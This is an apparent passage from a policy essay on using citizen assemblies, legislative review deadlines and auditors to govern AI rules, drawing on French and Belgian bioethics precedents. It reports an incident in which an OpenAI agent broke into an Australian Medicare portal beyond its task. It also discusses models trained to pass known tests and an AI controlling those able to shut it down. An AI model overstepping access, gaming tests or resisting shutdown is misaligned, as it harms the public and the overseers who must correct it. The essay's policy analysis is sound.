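Organisers can accept volunteers, select members by lot from a contractor's database, as France did in 2026, or select them by lot from the whole population. The sample design uses the whole population, pays participants and sends someone to visit people who do not reply. Many would still refuse. Compulsory service, like jury duty, would reduce the bias this causes, but some members would resent it and contribute little.

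The vague early recommendations in Belgium give some support to sceptics who doubt that citizens can judge technical questions. Organisers there responded by asking citizens to explain the reasons for each recommendation, so that lawmakers could pursue the aim even when the wording did not work. This suggests that citizens find drafting harder than judging, and experts can do the drafting, as *Chain of Alignment* proposed for AI. People can decide whether an AI agent may spend their money without asking, even if they do not understand how a company trains it. But they need to know how often it makes mistakes, and they should not have to rely on its maker for the figure.

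In France nobody has to answer the citizen panel. Under the sample design, the responsible minister and each large company concerned must accept, modify or refuse every recommendation in writing within four months, and give reasons. This deadline is realistic, since Belgian committees took about three and a half months to consider the housing recommendations, and gave their opinion on the seventh assembly, held on ageing in November 2025, in March 2026, according to the Parliament of the German-speaking Community (2026). The likely failure is a polite reply that commits nobody to anything. Citizens should therefore be able to question its writers at a public meeting, and again a year later.

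Missing a review date should not benefit whoever caused the delay. If safeguards lapsed when a review was late, companies would gain from the delay. The sample design keeps safeguards in force and lets temporary exemptions expire, as the exceptions to France's ban on embryo research did in 2011. This gives companies that rely on an exemption a reason to want the review finished. But legislators can always grant a last-minute extension, as the EU did when it postponed its high-risk rules.

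Finally, someone has to check whether AI models behave differently after the text of the rules changes. The convener could appoint an auditor, funded by a levy on companies, to run the same tests before and after each change. Some tests would have to stay secret so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them. The auditor would also need data, which even an established regulator may lack. Winston complained that the HFEA, the UK's fertility regulator, could not tell him how many frozen eggs became embryos or what happened to those embryos.

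A separate person should hear complaints about the consultation itself. France had a mediator for this in 2018, Louis Schweitzer, the former head of its anti-discrimination authority, according to the minutes of an Assemblée nationale hearing that September.

### How does AI differ from bioethics?

A parliament can amend a bioethics law, but it does not vote on company documents such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. It could require large developers to publish such documents, respond to citizens' recommendations and justify changes. California's SB 53 already requires a company to justify changes to its safety framework. Such a law leaves the wording to the company, so it would be easier to defend in countries whose constitutions protect companies' speech. Governments can also make these duties a condition of buying AI systems, and companies could accept them voluntarily.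 A company could still respond to every recommendation without changing anything, so parliament would have to legislate on matters such as children's safety.

Much of the evidence about AI is confidential. Bioethics reviewers can use public figures on transplants and fertility treatment, while AI reviewers may need internal tests, training methods and private conversations. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and, in some cases, test the models itself. A regulator with similar powers could examine the evidence in private and write a summary for the citizens. The company could ask the regulator to remove trade secrets but could not edit the conclusions. The citizens would have to trust the regulator, so employees who know that a summary is wrong need legal protection if they report it.

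AI products also cross borders, like the genetic tests that French people order from abroad despite the ban. The companies selling those tests may not follow European data protection law, and OPECST pointed out that one of them, 23andMe, had a large data leak in 2023. A national ban on an AI service would have similar gaps. Legislators have more power over companies that want to sell openly in their market, and the AI Act applies to those companies wherever they are based.

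AI rules can also apply to the people who use AI. France's health authority evaluates AI medical devices only when a company seeks reimbursement, so it evaluates a small minority of the digital tools used in care. But it also certifies hospitals, which lets it influence how they use the other tools. A voluntary charter may help where the law cannot apply. France has had one for neurotechnology since 2022, with almost fifty signatories, but the companies that most need such rules are free not to sign.

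A national review could also mean that one country's values govern a worldwide product. But a few companies, most of them American, already choose values for users everywhere, so having no review would not be neutral either. Companies can limit many changes to one country through local settings or system prompts, but a government could use the same method to make a chatbot deny a massacre. National reviews should therefore deal with matters such as age limits and consent, and leave factual answers alone. Rules that companies must train into a model for everyone, such as a refusal to help make biological weapons, need agreement among several countries. The Oviedo Convention is a precedent in medicine.

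### Three cases from 2026

The sample design has three routes, because some questions are more urgent or more disputed than others.

| Case | Route | Who decides | Time allowed | Rule in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal | Emergency rule | Regulator | Two weeks | None needed |
| AI companions for minors | Ordinary revision | Parliament, after a citizens' assembly | One year | Existing safeguards stay |
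| Handing decisions to superintelligent AI | Long public deliberation | Parliaments, after assemblies in several countries | Two to three years | No irreversible transfer of power |

In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister released at a senator's request to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

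If the law had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, the government would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days that may have passed before OpenAI noticed the breach. Companies therefore also need a duty to monitor their agents, and governments need a contact point staffed day and night. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to give the agencies a full account but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A brief first notice, followed by a full report, would solve that problem.

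An emergency rule suits this case because few people would dispute its aim and Parliament could easily reverse it. The regulator's rule would lapse after a year unless Parliament confirmed it. Safeguards would normally stay in force, but this exception is justified because nobody has voted for the rule.

Australia has no such route. On 10 November its government accepted eighteen recommendations from a review of the incident. One was to consider "mandatory, time-bound" safety reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) also reports plans for a regulator, but the government does not expect to introduce AI safety legislation until 2027.

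The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, deals with criminal offences separately from reporting duties. Lawmakers should do the same and leave the offence to an ordinary revision, because it raises difficult questions about fault and punishment.

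AI companions for minors also warrant an ordinary revision. Each company still sets its own rules, and the EU's list of high-risk uses leaves out most self-help chatbots. People disagree about the right age limit, how much parents should see and whether a chatbot may play a romantic partner. More research would help with the first two questions, but the answers also depend on how much freedom teenagers should have.

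Under the sample design, researchers would have three months to gather evidence, and an assembly would then have three months to deliberate. Ministers and companies would have the next four months to respond, and Parliament would have the final two months to vote. If Parliament missed its deadline, existing safeguards would remain in force.

The Belgian rules would let sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds join the assembly, and organisers could hold separate hearings for younger children. Without them, adults might support a complete ban on AI companions without considering a gay teenager who has nobody else to talk to. Belgium has faced a similar question about smartphones in schools. An assembly proposed a partial ban in 2022, and a later group argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025. Three years would be a long wait for rules on AI companions, so the regulator should be able to use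 its emergency power if a product encourages self-harm.

The third case needs much more time. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published by Axios in November 2026, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people), and in many cases should. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang said people should stay in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task such as driving a car, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

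Amodei's distinction is useful, but many cases fall in between. A city that lets AI time its traffic lights can switch the system off. A ministry that lets AI decide welfare claims could take the work back, though with difficulty if its experienced staff had left. A government that let an AI system control the people and machines able to shut it down might never recover its power. Supporters can argue that a wiser system would prevent wars or famines that human leaders cause. Opponents can reply that people have a right to govern themselves even when they do it badly. Better tests of AI could inform this dispute but not settle it.

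France's citizens' convention on the end of life spent 27 days on one question. A question about the future of self-government should get at least as much time, from assemblies in several countries that hear the same evidence and meet again as the technology changes. Because AI might advance faster than they could deliberate, the sample design forbids irreversible transfers of power until they finish. The ban would be hard to enforce across borders, and countries could also become dependent on AI gradually, without anybody deciding to give up control. The convener should therefore report each year on which public decisions people could still take back from AI, and how long that would take.
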